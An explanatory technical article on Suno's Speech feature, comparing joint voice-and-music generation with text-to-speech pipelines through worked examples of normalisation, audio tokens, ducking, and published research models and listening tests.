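# Suno Speech: generating voice and music in one model, compared with text-to-speech pipelines

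## What Suno Speech is and what Suno has disclosed

Suno Speech is a feature of Suno, a web and mobile service that generates songs from written descriptions. The user types an idea or a finished script, describes a voice and a style of music, and gets a recording of a synthetic voice speaking over newly generated background music. Suno opened the feature to all users as a beta on 1 October 2026. The company uses the name Speech for both the feature and the model behind it, and says that this one model produces the voice and the music together. People who make narration with music have usually worked in stages, using a text-to-speech program to read the script, getting the music elsewhere, and then combining the two recordings.

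Suno made its name with songs. According to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026), more than 100 million people have used Suno by its own count, and more than 2 million pay for a subscription. Investors valued the company at $5.4 billion in June 2026. On 9 September, three weeks before Speech, it released the v6 family of music models. Suno's *Introducing v6* (2026) describes v6 itself as the reliable flagship, v6-wild as a less predictable version for exploration, and v6-mini as a faster one that everyone can use; the first two require a paid plan. Constantin's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (2026) reported that Suno developed the family with the music companies Warner, BMG and Believe, and that it would retire all its older models, as it had agreed to when it settled with Warner in November 2025.

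### What a user gives Speech and gets back

Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, briefly describes how Speech works in the launch announcement, *Introducing Speech (beta)* (2026). The user first provides words, which can be "an idea, a poem or something you've written", and then describes the voice and the musical style. Speech produces spoken audio with original background music.

A poem already contains every word the voice will speak, but when given only an idea, some part of the product has to write a script. Brody does not identify that part. The obvious guess is that a language model drafts the script before the voice reads it, since Suno already offers a choice of models that write lyrics for songs.

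Most of the company's examples are small, personal uses. In its release note, Suno suggests bedtime stories over soft piano, hype speeches over stadium drums, and grocery lists in the style of ASMR (close, whispery recordings that some listeners find relaxing). Brody adds meditations, poems and pep talks, and recalls that the staff turned friends' text messages into overproduced dramatic readings and gave "ordinary voice notes unnecessarily epic scores". It is unclear whether Speech used the voice recordings themselves. Brody describes only typed input, so the staff may have typed out what the notes contained and had a synthetic voice read it. If Speech did accept the recordings, it was adding music to an existing voice instead of generating one.

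Brody calls all this "creative entertainment", the pleasure of making something for its own sake. Suno's co-founder and chief executive, Mikey Shulman, spoke about the launch in the same terms in remarks reported by the Telugu-language news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026). He pointed to people who write a poem and want music behind it, and said that Suno aims to be the destination for creative entertainment of every kind. Neither executive mentions commissioned work such as audiobooks, advertisements or training videos, which a client may send back over a single mispronounced name.

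Some Suno users wanted spoken narration well before October. In *Make Suno AI Speak Not Sing*, Whittaker described how to get it from V5, a song model Suno has since retired, by combining restrictive style descriptions with text formatted as spoken word. Whittaker warned that the method would not always work because Suno's models were made for music. A Suno model could therefore sometimes produce spoken words over a backing track before Speech, in which they are the expected result.

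### Release and availability

Suno tested Speech with a small group of users for about a month before opening the beta to everyone. It works on the web and in the mobile app. According to *Suno Guide*, a third-party reference updated on 2 December 2026, all of Suno's plans include it: Free, Pro at $10 a month, Premier at $30 and Platinum at $120. This is consistent with Brody's statement that the beta is open to everyone.

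The cost of a single recording is less clear. Suno charges 10 credits for a standard song request, which returns two versions, but the price table in *Suno Guide* does not list Speech. Commercial rights to Speech recordings are also unclear. For songs, Suno grants commercial use only to paying subscribers, and only for songs they have downloaded within a monthly allowance. If the same rules cover Speech, someone on the free plan can make a bedtime story for a child but cannot use it in a podcast that carries advertising.

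### Text-to-speech, conditioning, mixes and stems

Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns written text into a spoken recording, normally of the voice alone. Adobe's *Generate speech from text* describes a tool in which users paste in text or upload a file, and can then adjust the accent, language, speed and pitch. Programmers can generate speech by sending a short request to a TTS model. Cloudflare's usage page for one commercial model, *MiniMax Speech 2.8 Turbo*, gives an example request with a sentence to read, the name of a voice ("English_expressive_narrator") and numbers for speed, volume and pitch, but no field for music. The reply is a link to an MP3 file.

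Conditioning is information that steers a model's output. In the MiniMax request, it is the sentence, the voice name and the numbers. In Speech, it is the user's text and two plain-language descriptions, one of the voice and one of the music. If Suno's account is right, a single model has to follow both descriptions at once without mixing them up, so that "soft" in "soft piano" does not also make the narrator whisper.

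A mix is a single recording in which voice and music have been added together, and the addition is literal. Digital audio is a long list of numbers, tens of thousands for each second, that trace the shape of the sound wave. If v(t) is the number for the voice at moment t, and m(t) the number for the music at whatever loudness the producer has chosen, then the mix is

x(t) = v(t) + m(t).

A stem is a separate recording of one component, here v or m alone. A producer who has the stems can lower the music under a quiet sentence, or replace one misread word, and then add the two together again. Someone who has only the mix knows x at each moment, but infinitely many pairs of v and m add up to the same x. Software can still estimate the stems, because voices and instruments have recognisable patterns. This is called source separation, and Suno sells a tool that does it for songs. One of its options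 splits the mix into two stems, a chosen voice or instrument and everything else.

### One model, one track

Brody's central claim is that Speech is "the first audio model that generates voice and music together as one cohesive track". Suno says in the release note that Speech creates a speech and its soundtrack "together, in one take". Brody is claiming both that one model generates the voice and music at the same time and that Speech was the first to do this. Whether it was the first depends on what earlier models could do.

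If that is accurate, Speech uses joint generation, in which one model produces voice and music together in the same audio signal. It would therefore differ from a TTS pipeline, in which voice and music are made separately and then mixed.

The wording is consistent with at least two designs. A model could generate x directly, with no separate voice or music at any stage. It could also generate v and m side by side, with each influencing the other, and add them together in a last step. Either could loosely be described as one model that makes one track. Users would notice the difference, because the second design produces real stems that Suno could offer for download, while the first produces only a mix that separation software would have to split. "In one take" suggests a single pass, but it is a recording-studio phrase in a promotional sentence and shouldn't be treated as an engineering specification.

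### Whether Speech runs on v6

Neither Brody's announcement nor the release note connects Speech with v6. The evidence for a connection is circumstantial but reasonable. Speech was tested for a month before 1 October, so testing began around the start of September, within days of the v6 release. Suno was also retiring its older models at the time. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026) attributes this news to Brody. *Suno Guide* quotes the company's plan to "move Suno entirely onto the v6 generation", and lists the three v6 models and customised versions of them as the only ones that users can now generate with.

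That list, however, is part of a history of Suno's song models. Suno calls the v6 family "music models" and Speech an "audio model", which may be a deliberate distinction or just a choice of wording. Europa Press' *Suno incorpora la generación de voz a su plataforma de música* (2026), a news report based on Suno's announcement, describes Speech as a new generative model. Even if Speech is new, it could still descend from v6, since developers often make a new model by training an existing one further on different data.

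Until Suno says which, facts about v6 can't be assumed to apply to Speech. For example, the v6 models generate up to eight minutes at a time, and paying subscribers get a better model than free users do, but Speech may differ on either point.

### Architecture, training data and test scores

Brody's announcement contains no technical description of Speech, so outsiders have to infer how it works from published research on other models. The missing details include the architecture, meaning the kind of network Suno used, how that network represents sound, and whether it builds a recording piece by piece or all at once.

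Suno also did not describe Speech's training data in the announcement, and the v6 precedent helps very little because Suno's licences from Warner and BMG cover music catalogues. Suno presumably trained Speech on recordings of people speaking, perhaps broadcasts and podcasts that already had music underneath, or separate voice and music recordings that Suno mixed. According to *Suno Guide*, the news site 404 Media reported in July 2026 that leaked Suno source code from 2023 and 2024 included a tool for collecting podcasts through their RSS feeds. That code is two years older than Speech and cannot show what Suno trained Speech on.

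Suno also has a legal reason to be cautious on the subject, although it has not cited this itself. Record companies have sued it for training on copyrighted recordings without permission. Warner has settled, but Andhrajyothy reports that Universal's and Sony's cases are still pending.

The third omission is test results. Suno gives no word error rate, which is the share of words wrong, missing or added when a recording is transcribed and compared with its script. It also reports no listening test comparing Speech with a good TTS voice paired with separately made music. Brody concedes that British accents "occasionally" wander and that dramatic pauses can run very long, but he gives no figure for how often either happens.

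Suno's release notes from the five weeks after the launch do not fill these gaps. They cover albums, shared workspaces, its editing software and a connector for AI assistants, but not Speech. Shulman's launch remarks were about what people might make with Speech, and Europa Press added no technical detail.

IT之家's *业界首个：AI音乐制作平台Suno推出Speech语音生成功能* (2026), a Chinese news item from two days after the launch, describes Speech as the first "end-to-end", "closed-source" model (端到端 and 闭源) to generate a reading and its background music in one go. An end-to-end model goes from input to finished output without separately built stages, and a closed-source model is one whose developer keeps its code and trained weights private. Neither term occurs in Brody's announcement or in the release note on Speech. IT之家 attributes the claim to be first to Suno, but it introduces the sentence containing these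 two terms with 据悉 ("reportedly") and names no source for it, so the terms are best read as the reporter's own description.

IT之家's description of Speech as "closed-source" is safe enough, since Suno has announced it only as a feature inside its own product. The word also narrows the claim. Brody calls Speech the first model of its kind without qualification, whereas IT之家's sentence would still be true if someone else had already released an open one. "End-to-end" is a reasonable paraphrase of Brody's claim but doesn't independently confirm it, and the term would be less apt if a separate language model writes the script, which is possible.

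## How a text-to-speech pipeline makes narration with music

A TTS pipeline can also make the bedtime story over soft piano that Suno suggests for Speech. The steps are easiest to follow with a particular text, here one of 60 words:

> Dr. Owl lived at 12 Elm St. Every night at 8:30 she read to the mice. Tonight the wind was loud, and Niamh, the smallest mouse, began to cry. "Hush," said Dr. Owl. "The wind is only the sky breathing." Niamh listened. The sky breathed in and out. Before Dr. Owl reached the last page, every mouse was asleep.

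The reading takes 24 seconds at an unhurried 150 words a minute. With three seconds of piano before the first word and three after the last, the finished recording lasts 30 seconds.

### From script to speech sounds

Text normalisation replaces the script's abbreviations and numerals with the words to be spoken, so "Dr." becomes "doctor", "12" becomes "twelve" and "8:30" becomes "eight thirty". "St." is harder because it can stand for "street" or "saint", and its full stop here marks both the abbreviation and the end of the sentence. Software that misses the sentence break will read from the address into "Every night" without a pause.

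The next step is to convert the words to phonemes, the individual sounds of a language. Older systems look words up in a dictionary and use spelling rules for any that are missing. When the owl "read" to the mice, the verb is in the past tense, so it has to rhyme with "bed", and "wind" has to rhyme with "pinned". The Irish name Niamh is pronounced "Neev", which English spelling rules will not produce.

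Many current models learn to turn raw text into sound without either step, but they still make mistakes. In *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested six TTS models on 1,375 Chinese and English cases containing numbers, abbreviations, codes and formulas. A language model compared a transcript of each recording with a list of acceptable readings. Their own model had the best English score, 65.7%, and no model scored above 63.3% on abbreviations and acronyms. They chose difficult cases ("CRISPR", "sales-2024@ali.com"), so models should do better on "Dr. Owl". Still, a producer can easily type "Doctor Owl" and "twelve Elm Street" instead.

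Some models accept phonetic spelling, which the producer can use for the mouse's name. In *MOSS-TTS Technical Report*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a model that accepts the International Phonetic Alphabet between slashes, so the producer can write /niːv/. In a small internal test, they replaced a short stretch of each of 100 English texts with phonetic spelling and measured a WER of 4.32% on the replaced words.

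### Duration, pitch and waveform in the older design

FastSpeech (2019) and its successor FastSpeech 2 are well-known examples of a design that handles timing explicitly. A duration predictor assigns each phoneme a whole number of frames, which are slices of time of around 10 milliseconds. "Hush" has three phonemes. If the predictor gives them 8, 12 and 20 frames, the word lasts 0.4 seconds. To slow the narrator down by a quarter, the software multiplies every duration by 1.25, and "hush" becomes 10, 15 and 25 frames, or half a second. If dᵢ is the number of frames for phoneme i, and h is the length of a frame, the whole reading lasts

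T = h(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ).

The producer therefore knows the length of the speech before the pipeline generates any audio. Skipped and repeated words are also rare, because every phoneme gets its frames exactly once.

FastSpeech 2 adds predictors for pitch and loudness. An acoustic model combines all of this into a mel-spectrogram, a table of the sound's energy in each frequency band, frame by frame. A vocoder then converts the table into a waveform. The waveform has 24,000 numbers a second, so the owl story needs 576,000.

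Each module tends to fail in its own way. A duration or pitch predictor trained to minimise average error tends to predict typical values, so "hush" comes out at the same even pace as the address. Buzzing or muffled sound points to the acoustic model or the vocoder.

### Audio tokens and a voice sample

In Xiang and colleagues' model, a language model takes over most of this work. It predicts audio tokens, discrete codes that each stand for part of a short slice of sound. Their tokenizer, the network that turns recorded speech into such codes, produces 12.5 tokens a second from a vocabulary of 59,049, so the owl story comes to 300 tokens. The model generates them in order, each depending on the script s, the voice sample r and all the tokens before it:

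P(a₁, …, aₙ | s, r) = P(a₁ | s, r) × P(a₂ | a₁, s, r) × … × P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁, s, r).

The model is autoregressive, meaning it generates each token based on the ones before it. It has no separate settings for duration and pitch. The length of a word such as "hush" depends on how many tokens the model generates for it, and the story ends when the model produces a stop token.

The tokens are too coarse to turn directly into good sound, so a second network, a flow-matching model, starts from random noise and reshapes it in small steps into a mel-spectrogram. A vocoder then converts the mel-spectrogram into a waveform. Xiang and colleagues feed the flow-matching model the language model's internal states instead of the tokens, because one token per slice of audio loses detail about the voice and its rhythm.

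Using fewer tokens per second of audio reduces the computation needed for generation, but each token has to represent a longer slice of audio. When Xiang and colleagues halved the rate from 25 tokens a second to 12.5 and kept a vocabulary of 6,561 codes, English WER rose from 2.57% to 3.21%, and similarity to the sampled voice fell from 73.6 to 61.6 out of 100. Enlarging the vocabulary to 59,049 codes made both better than they had been at 25 tokens a second, with a WER of 2.37% and a similarity of 77.5.

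Developers have chosen different compromises. *TTSonic* (2026) keeps the higher rate of one token every 40 milliseconds, with each token drawn from 16,384 possible codes. Gong and colleagues use 12.5 slices a second but describe each with up to 32 codes. The first code gives a rough version of the sound, and each later one reduces the remaining error. The owl story would take as many as 9,600 codes this way, but their tokenizer can rebuild the waveform without a flow-matching stage.

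The voice comes from a short recording. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes cloning a voice from three seconds of speech, with a model trained on more than 5 million hours. *Optimality of FSQ Tokens for Continuous Diffusion for Categorical Data* (2026) explains how CosyVoice2, an open TTS model from 2024, uses the recording twice. The language model receives the recording's transcript and tokens before the new script, and continues in the same speaking style. The flow-matching model receives a numerical summary of the speaker, because the tokens preserve the words well but may not preserve timbre, the quality that distinguishes one voice from another. Errors in the narrator's voice and errors in delivery can therefore come from different parts of the system.

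Without explicit durations, a model can repeat a phrase, skip one or fail to stop. The risk is small for a short text. On a standard English test, Xiang and colleagues' model had a WER of 1.54%, about one word in the owl story, compared with 2.14% for recordings of real people. Gong and colleagues checked such cases by hand and found that, once WER is below about 2%, the speech recogniser makes most of the remaining errors. Longer texts raise WER more for some models than for others. In Xiang and colleagues' test of unbroken readings, CosyVoice3's WER rose from 7.45% on English texts of about 250 words to 38.78% at about 450 words, while their own model's rose from 3.30% to 4.85%.

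Token models can also recover some of the old control over length. Gong and colleagues let the user set the length by requesting a number of tokens, at 12.5 tokens per second of speech. For English targets between ten seconds and a minute, the average error was 0.36%. With that error, a request for 300 tokens, or 24 seconds, would be off by less than a tenth of a second.

None of these models generates music, partly because developers keep it out of the training data. Gong and colleagues collected podcasts, audiobooks and broadcasts, suppressed background noise, and discarded segments with poor sound or too little speech. They wanted each training example to contain one voice, "free from overlapping voices, music, and significant background noise".

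### Finding the music and placing it

The producer can take a piano piece from a library or generate one from a prompt such as "slow solo piano lullaby, no drums". A library piece is predictable, but its length and climaxes are already set. If it lasts three minutes and builds at 0:20, someone has to cut it down or pick a quieter passage. A music generator can make a 30-second piece on request, though it may add an unwanted instrument or end abruptly.

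Either way, the voice and the piano are made separately. A typical music generator receives a description and a length, but not the information that the owl speaks softly at one point or that the mice are asleep by the end. Any fit between the voice and the music comes from the producer's description and the timeline.

It makes sense to record the voice first because its exact length is hard to predict. Once the speech is finished, the producer can start it at 3 seconds and end the piano at 30. To match the music to a particular word, the producer can use forced alignment, in which software takes the recording and its script and works out when each word begins and ends. If "Hush" starts 10 seconds into the reading, it falls at 13 seconds on the timeline, and the producer can thin out the piano there.

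### Ducking and the final mix

The piano should be audible in the introduction and stay out of the way once the narrator starts. Ducking does this by lowering the music automatically while someone is speaking. In the formula for the mix, v(t) is the voice as before, but m(t) is now the music at its original level, and a number called the gain, g(t), multiplies it at each moment:

y(t) = v(t) + g(t)m(t).

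Producers usually set levels in decibels (dB). A change of G decibels is a gain of 10^(G/20), so lowering the music by 18 dB gives it a gain of 10^(−0.9), or about 0.126, and lowering it by 20 dB gives it a gain of 0.1.

Suppose that at one moment the voice has the value 0.30 and the piano 0.50, on a scale from −1 to 1. At full level they add up to 0.80, most of it piano. Turning the piano down by 18 dB multiplies its value by 0.126, so the sum becomes 0.30 + 0.126 × 0.50 = 0.363. At 20 dB down, the sum is 0.35. Turning the piano down also prevents clipping, the distortion that occurs when a sum goes past the end of the scale. A voice at 0.7 and a piano at 0.6 would add up to 1.3 at full level, but only about 0.78 with the piano 18 dB down.

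These figures measure how far the piano drops from its original level. An 18 dB drop puts it 18 dB below the narrator only if the two recordings started equally loud, so the producer should match their loudness first.

For the owl story, g(t) might start at 0.5 (6 dB down), fall to 0.126 over the half-second before "Doctor", stay there for 24 seconds, then rise again and fade to zero. Software can plan this curve from the timeline, or it can lower the music whenever v(t) passes a threshold. The threshold method needs tuning. If it lowers the music only after the voice has begun, the piano is still loud under the first syllable. If it raises the music again too quickly, the piano gets louder in the gap between "The sky breathed in" and "The sky breathed out", then drops a moment later.

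### Redoing one stage

The producer still has both stems, so how far a correction spreads depends on where the fault entered.

| Fault | What to redo | What else it affects |
|---|---|---|
| "St." comes out as "saint" | Correct the text and regenerate that sentence | Start times of everything after it |
| Niamh's name is wrong | Add a phonetic spelling and regenerate two sentences | Start times, and perhaps the match in tone |
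| The piano is too busy | Choose or generate another piece | The mix only |
| The piano covers "Hush" | Change g(t) | The mix only |

Speech is the hardest part to change because the timeline depends on it. A model that samples its tokens will also read a sentence differently each time, and the new version may not match the pace or pitch of the sentences around it. Requesting the original length at least helps preserve the timing. For English clips of three to ten seconds, Gong and colleagues report an average length error of 1.48%, or about 0.06 seconds on a four-second sentence.

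### Pipelines that a language model assembles

A language model can do the producer's work. *WavJourney* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to turn a short instruction into a structured list with an entry for every sound. Speech entries give the character and the words, music and effects entries give a description and a length, and every entry has a volume. Foreground entries follow one another without overlap, and background entries play underneath them. A conventional program then turns the list into calls to specialised models: Bark, an early speech model from Suno, for voices, MusicGen for music and AudioGen for effects. The owl story would become several speech entries, a background piano and probably some wind, even though the request didn't mention it.

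*PodAgent* (Xiao, He and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the words and voices of podcasts. A language model plays a host, guests and a writer in turn to produce a conversation, and matches each speaker to one of 222 English voices. *PodAgent* handles music and sound effects the way WavJourney does, and the paper lists the placement of both as something to improve.

Two systems from 2026 generate the speech before setting the final timeline. In *Audio-Oscar* (2026), by Duan, Xu and colleagues, the language model can move a finished line of speech but can't change its text or length, and it fits the music and effects around the measured durations. It can then specify fades, ducking, equalisation and reverberation for individual sounds. Another model checks the complete mix for faults that no single file contains, such as music masking a voice, and sends corrections to the mixer.

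*AuDirector* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks the parts earlier. A second model scores each clip, and the system regenerates those below a threshold and keeps the best attempt. The user can then type a request like "lower the background music volume", and the system redoes only the part concerned. Human reviewers checked 200 such requests and found that the system carried out 90% of them correctly, including 96% of volume changes and 84% of requests to insert or delete sounds. They judged whether the system edited its script as intended, which is easier than making the result sound right.

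### Listening tests of these systems

Liu and colleagues generated stories of 30 to 60 seconds from 50 titles and had at least ten people rate each recording from 1 to 5. WavJourney averaged 3.28 for how engaging it was and 3.52 for relevance. AudioGen and AudioLDM, which generate all the sound at once, scored between 2.09 and 2.18 on both. WavJourney scored clearly higher, but the other two were weak baselines. They are general sound generators, and their speech was often unintelligible in the paper's own examples, so the result mostly confirms that a story needs a proper speech model. The researchers also acknowledge that combining separately made sounds can give an artificial result, especially for music, where beats, chords and melody have to line up.

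Xiao and colleagues barely tested PodAgent's music. Six listeners judged whether the voices in 40 podcasts suited their roles, and approved 87.4% of them. Nine others compared speech made with and without instructions on speaking style, and preferred the instructed version by 0.2 to 0.9 points on a scale from −3 to 3. *PodEval* (2025), a later evaluation of podcast generators, gave PodAgent good ratings for how well its speech and music were balanced and suited each other, but rated the best human-made podcasts higher.

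Ren and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving WavJourney, PodAgent and AuDirector the same language model and sound generators. Ten people rated the results from 1 to 5. For how well music and effects fitted the text, AuDirector scored 3.74, PodAgent 3.60 and WavJourney 3.30. The margins reported with these scores are between 0.44 and 0.61, much wider than the gap between the top two. PodAgent scored slightly higher than AuDirector on overall appeal, 4.04 to 4.01. The two differed more on the emotion of the voices, where AuDirector scored 4.17 and PodAgent 3.60. Better planning seems to have improved the voice acting more than the music.

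The comparison by Duan and colleagues included Any2Speech, a single model that generates speech together with its background sounds. Ten listeners rated 20 scenes and preferred Audio-Oscar to both Any2Speech and WavJourney. A larger comparison, on 601 scene descriptions, used an AI model as the judge. For the 401 descriptions based on real recordings, the judge found 92% of the requested sounds in Audio-Oscar's output, 87% in WavJourney's and 80% in Any2Speech's. Any2Speech scored highest of the three on sound quality, with 4.17 out of 5, compared with 4.13 for Audio-Oscar and 3.84 for WavJourney. The real recordings scored 4.25.

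These scores call for some caution because the judge had also written the 401 descriptions, and Duan and colleagues could use Any2Speech only through its public website. On the other 200 descriptions, which weren't based on recordings, Any2Speech scored well below Audio-Oscar on quality too, at 3.53 to 4.06, and produced only 52% of the requested sounds. Audio-Oscar's thoroughness makes it slower, however. On ten sampled scenes, it took between 156 and 330 seconds per scene, depending on the language model used, while WavJourney took 96.

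## How one model can generate voice and music in the same signal

One model can generate voice and music together because current audio models work on a compressed description of sound, and the same kind of description can represent a narrator, a piano or both at once.

### Audio tokens for a mix

The compressed description consists of audio tokens, as in the TTS models. They come from a neural codec, a pair of networks: an encoder that turns each frame of a recording into tokens and a decoder that turns the tokens back into sound. Suno's Bark, the early speech model that WavJourney used for its voices, relies on Meta's open codec EnCodec. Coqui's *Bark*, a documentation page for a speech software library, lists the settings as 24,000 audio samples a second, 75 frames a second, and 8 codes per frame. Each code identifies one of 1,024 entries in a codebook.

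A frame covers 320 samples, or about 13 milliseconds. The encoder condenses them into a vector, a list of numbers, and replaces the vector with the nearest entry in the first codebook. It then finds the entry in the second codebook nearest to the remaining error, and continues in the same way through all eight codebooks. For example, if the vector were the single number 0.73 and the first codebook contained 0, 0.5 and 1, the encoder would choose 0.5, leaving an error of 0.23. If the second codebook contained −0.2, 0 and 0.2, it would choose 0.2, reducing the error to 0.03. Eight codebooks of 1,024 entries hold only 8,192 vectors, but their combinations can describe 1,024⁸ different frames, about 10²⁴.

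Nothing in this procedure tells voices from instruments. If a frame contains the "sh" of "Hush" over a low piano note, its eight codes describe the combined sound. A developer can also run the voice and the piano through the codec separately, so that each gets eight codes per frame. For a two-minute recording, the mix needs

120 seconds × 75 frames × 8 codes = 72,000 codes,

and separate voice and music streams need 144,000.

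Even two streams are far shorter than the raw waveform, which would have 2.88 million samples. Each code carries 10 bits, so a single stream for the mix carries 6,000 bits a second and a pair of streams carries 12,000. A model with two streams may therefore sound better simply because it has more codes to describe the sound.

### Predicting tokens in order

An autoregressive model generates the tokens of a mix the same way a TTS model generates the tokens of a voice, except that the conditioning also includes a description of the music. *SongGen* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a song model that uses a shortcut from MusicGen to generate codes in fewer steps. In each step it predicts one code from every codebook, but each codebook runs one step behind the one before it, so the second code for a frame can still depend on the first. The two-minute mix has 72,000 codes in 9,000 frames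 and would take 9,007 steps, because the eighth codebook finishes seven steps late.

With two streams, the developer can have the model predict the voice and music codes for a frame in the same step, 16 at a time, which leaves the number of steps almost unchanged. The model can instead alternate between voice and music, which takes about 18,000 steps. Alternating takes much more computation because these models are transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer relates each position in a sequence to all the earlier ones, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of pairs of positions.

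### Removing noise from a whole segment

A diffusion model generates all parts of a segment together. In one common version, developers take a compressed recording z, add random noise ε to it, and train a network on the result:

z_t = (1 − t)z + tε.

Here t is the amount of noise, from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise). The network receives z_t, t and the conditioning, and learns which way to change the numbers to get closer to z. To make a new recording, the model starts from pure noise at t = 1 and moves towards t = 0 in small steps.

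The compressed recording is usually a grid of continuous numbers instead of codes. The codec that Lei, Xu and colleagues built for another song model in *LeVo* (2025) uses 25 frames a second, with 64 numbers in each. Two minutes of audio therefore takes 192,000 numbers, and the model revises all of them at every step. The researchers used 50 steps when they measured its speed.

A diffusion model changes the whole segment together, so the end of a story can affect the music at the beginning. In an autoregressive model, sound affects only what comes after it, although the model has the full script from the start. An autoregressive model can determine the length as it generates, while a diffusion model normally needs a length before it begins.

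*LeVo 2* (Lei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a successor from much the same group, states that diffusion avoids the losses of discrete codes but has trouble placing speech sounds at the right moments and keeping a long song consistent. Its own figures for phoneme error rate, which is like WER but counts individual speech sounds, are less clear-cut. DiffRhythm 2 and ACE-Step 1.5, which it classes as diffusion-based, had rates of 11.88% and 19.35%, while YuE, an autoregressive model, had 20.09%.

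Many systems combine the two methods. Both versions of LeVo use a language model to predict tokens and a diffusion model to turn them into sound. The TTS models in the previous section similarly pass their output to a flow-matching network. An audio model described as autoregressive may therefore contain a diffusion stage.

### Independent, accompaniment and joint generation

Whichever method a developer uses, they also have to decide which signals depend on which others. Let v be the voice, m the music at its final level, and y the mix. A vertical bar means "given", and ~ means that the model samples from the distribution on the right.

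Independent generation is the ordinary pipeline:

v ~ p(v | script, voice), m ~ p(m | style), y = v + m.

Accompaniment generation makes the voice first and then fits music to it:

v ~ p(v | script, voice), m ~ p(m | v, style), y = v + m.

Joint generation draws the mix itself:

y ~ p(y | script, description).

In the owl story, suppose the narrator is equally likely to say "Hush" at 12 or 13 seconds, and the piano is equally likely to pause at 12 or 13. If the voice and piano are generated independently, the word and the pause coincide half the time, unless a producer moves one of them. An accompaniment model receives the finished voice, so it can pause the piano on the word every time. But it can't move the word, so if the word falls in the middle of a musical phrase, the piano has to break off there. A joint model could delay the word until the phrase ends.

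In an autoregressive joint model, each new frame depends on earlier frames of the mix, which contain both the voice and the piano. The piano at 11 seconds can affect how the narrator sounds at 12, which can affect the piano at 13. In the accompaniment formula, the distribution for v does not depend on m, so the voice can affect the music but not the other way around.

A joint distribution over voice v and music m can always be written as p(v) × p(m | v), so an accompaniment system could in principle produce the same range of results as a joint one. To do so, its voice model would have to learn how people read when music is playing, including the pauses they leave for it. An ordinary TTS model has little chance to learn this because developers remove recordings with music from its training data. Even a voice model trained for this purpose would finish the reading before the system generated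 the particular piano part.

Many song generation systems produce the voice and the music separately. Melodist generates the singing and then the instruments, and MelodyLM writes a melody before doing the same. *Freestyler* generates a rap to fit existing music. According to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), SongCreator later combined the two parts in one language model, as token sequences that interact. *LaDA-Band* (2026) still takes the older approach and generates accompaniment for a given vocal.

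### Why a joint model may have no voice stem

A model that draws y has to get only the sum right. If c stands for the conditioning, the probability of a mix adds up the probabilities of all the ways to divide it between voice and music:

p(y | c) = Σᵥ p(v, y − v | c).

Training on mixed recordings teaches the model to produce the left side of this equation without having to calculate any particular v on the right. In the earlier mixing example, a voice value of 0.30 and a lowered piano value of 0.063 gave 0.363, and a model can output 0.363 without ever producing 0.30.

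Asking for the same script without music doesn't recover the missing voice stem. The model would generate a new reading, with different timing and intonation, that wouldn't fit the original piano part. Only source separation can estimate the voice in the original recording.

A joint model can instead generate v and m as a pair, each depending on the history of both:

p(vₜ, mₜ | v₁, …, vₜ₋₁, m₁, …, mₜ₋₁, c).

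This keeps the two-way influence and gives the voice its own tokens, but it may still not give the user a clean voice recording. In LeVo, a single decoder reconstructs the finished song from the voice and accompaniment tokens together, so the two are mixed in the audio. Lei, Xu and colleagues also had to run source separation on ordinary songs to get their training tracks. A model trained that way may learn the separation software's mistakes, such as a trace of drums in the vocal.

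### Bark, Suno's model from 2023

Bark is the only Suno audio model whose workings are public in any detail. It was released in April 2023, according to Contrary Research, which profiles private companies. Its model card on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, describes three transformers that run one after another. EnCodec then turns their output into sound.

The first transformer predicts semantic tokens from the text, which give a coarse outline of the audio. Coqui's settings specify 49.9 semantic tokens per second from a vocabulary of 10,000, so the clip needs about 500. The second transformer converts these tokens into the first two EnCodec codes for each frame, or 1,500 codes in all. Hugging Face's *Bark* documentation describes both models as autoregressive.

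The third transformer fills in the remaining six codebooks, which adds 4,500 codes. It completes one codebook at a time, using the sum of the vectors for the codebooks already present. For each frame it can use the frames on either side, because it isn't autoregressive in time. EnCodec's decoder then converts the clip's 6,000 codes into 240,000 samples.

No stage has a separate channel for music. If the semantic tokens outline a voice over a guitar, the later stages add detail to that combination. Suno's *Bark* documentation lists music, background noise and simple sound effects among the possible outputs, along with laughing, sighing and crying. Structurally, Bark therefore already generated the combined signal y directly, although it was usually used for speech alone.

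The documentation also warns that Bark is "not a conventional text-to-speech model" and can "deviate in unexpected ways from provided prompts". Like the token-based TTS models, Bark has no explicit durations to keep its output matched to the text. Because it can also generate any sound after any text, it may produce a noise that nobody requested.

Suno hasn't indicated that Speech uses any part of Bark, and the company has released several generations of song models since Bark. But with Bark, Suno was already generating speech and music from one set of tokens more than three years before Speech.

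### Experiments with one stream and two

Researchers have compared mixed and separate streams mainly in songs, where listeners also have to understand words over instruments. Liu, Ding and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using SongGen, a model that can generate either. They trained it on about 2,000 hours of song clips, averaging 15 seconds each, and tested it on 326 examples.

In the basic mixed mode, the music was good but the singing was often unclear. The researchers think this happens because accompaniment has more energy and changes more predictably than vocals, so a model can reduce its training error fastest by concentrating on the instruments. Vocals are also sparser, and they carry the words.

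Their remedy, "Mixed Pro", keeps the single stream but adds a second task during training. The model also has to predict the tokens of the isolated voice, and the training error becomes

L = L_mixed + λL_vocal,

where λ sets how much the voice counts. Once training is over, the extra part has no further use, and the model still generates only mixed tokens.

| SongGen version | Phoneme error rate | Vocal quality | Harmony of voice and music | Overall quality |
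|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 51.84% | 3.55 | 3.39 | 3.58 |
| Mixed Pro | 40.58% | 4.07 | 4.01 | 3.96 |
| Two streams in parallel, music one step ahead | 47.00% | 3.51 | 3.21 | 3.40 |
| Two streams alternating, music first | 39.46% | 4.15 | 3.82 | 3.95 |

The last three columns are average listener ratings. Real songs scored 4.49 for vocal quality and 4.47 for harmony. The error rates are high partly because they include mistakes by the speech recogniser, which transcribes singing poorly, so they are mainly useful for comparing versions.

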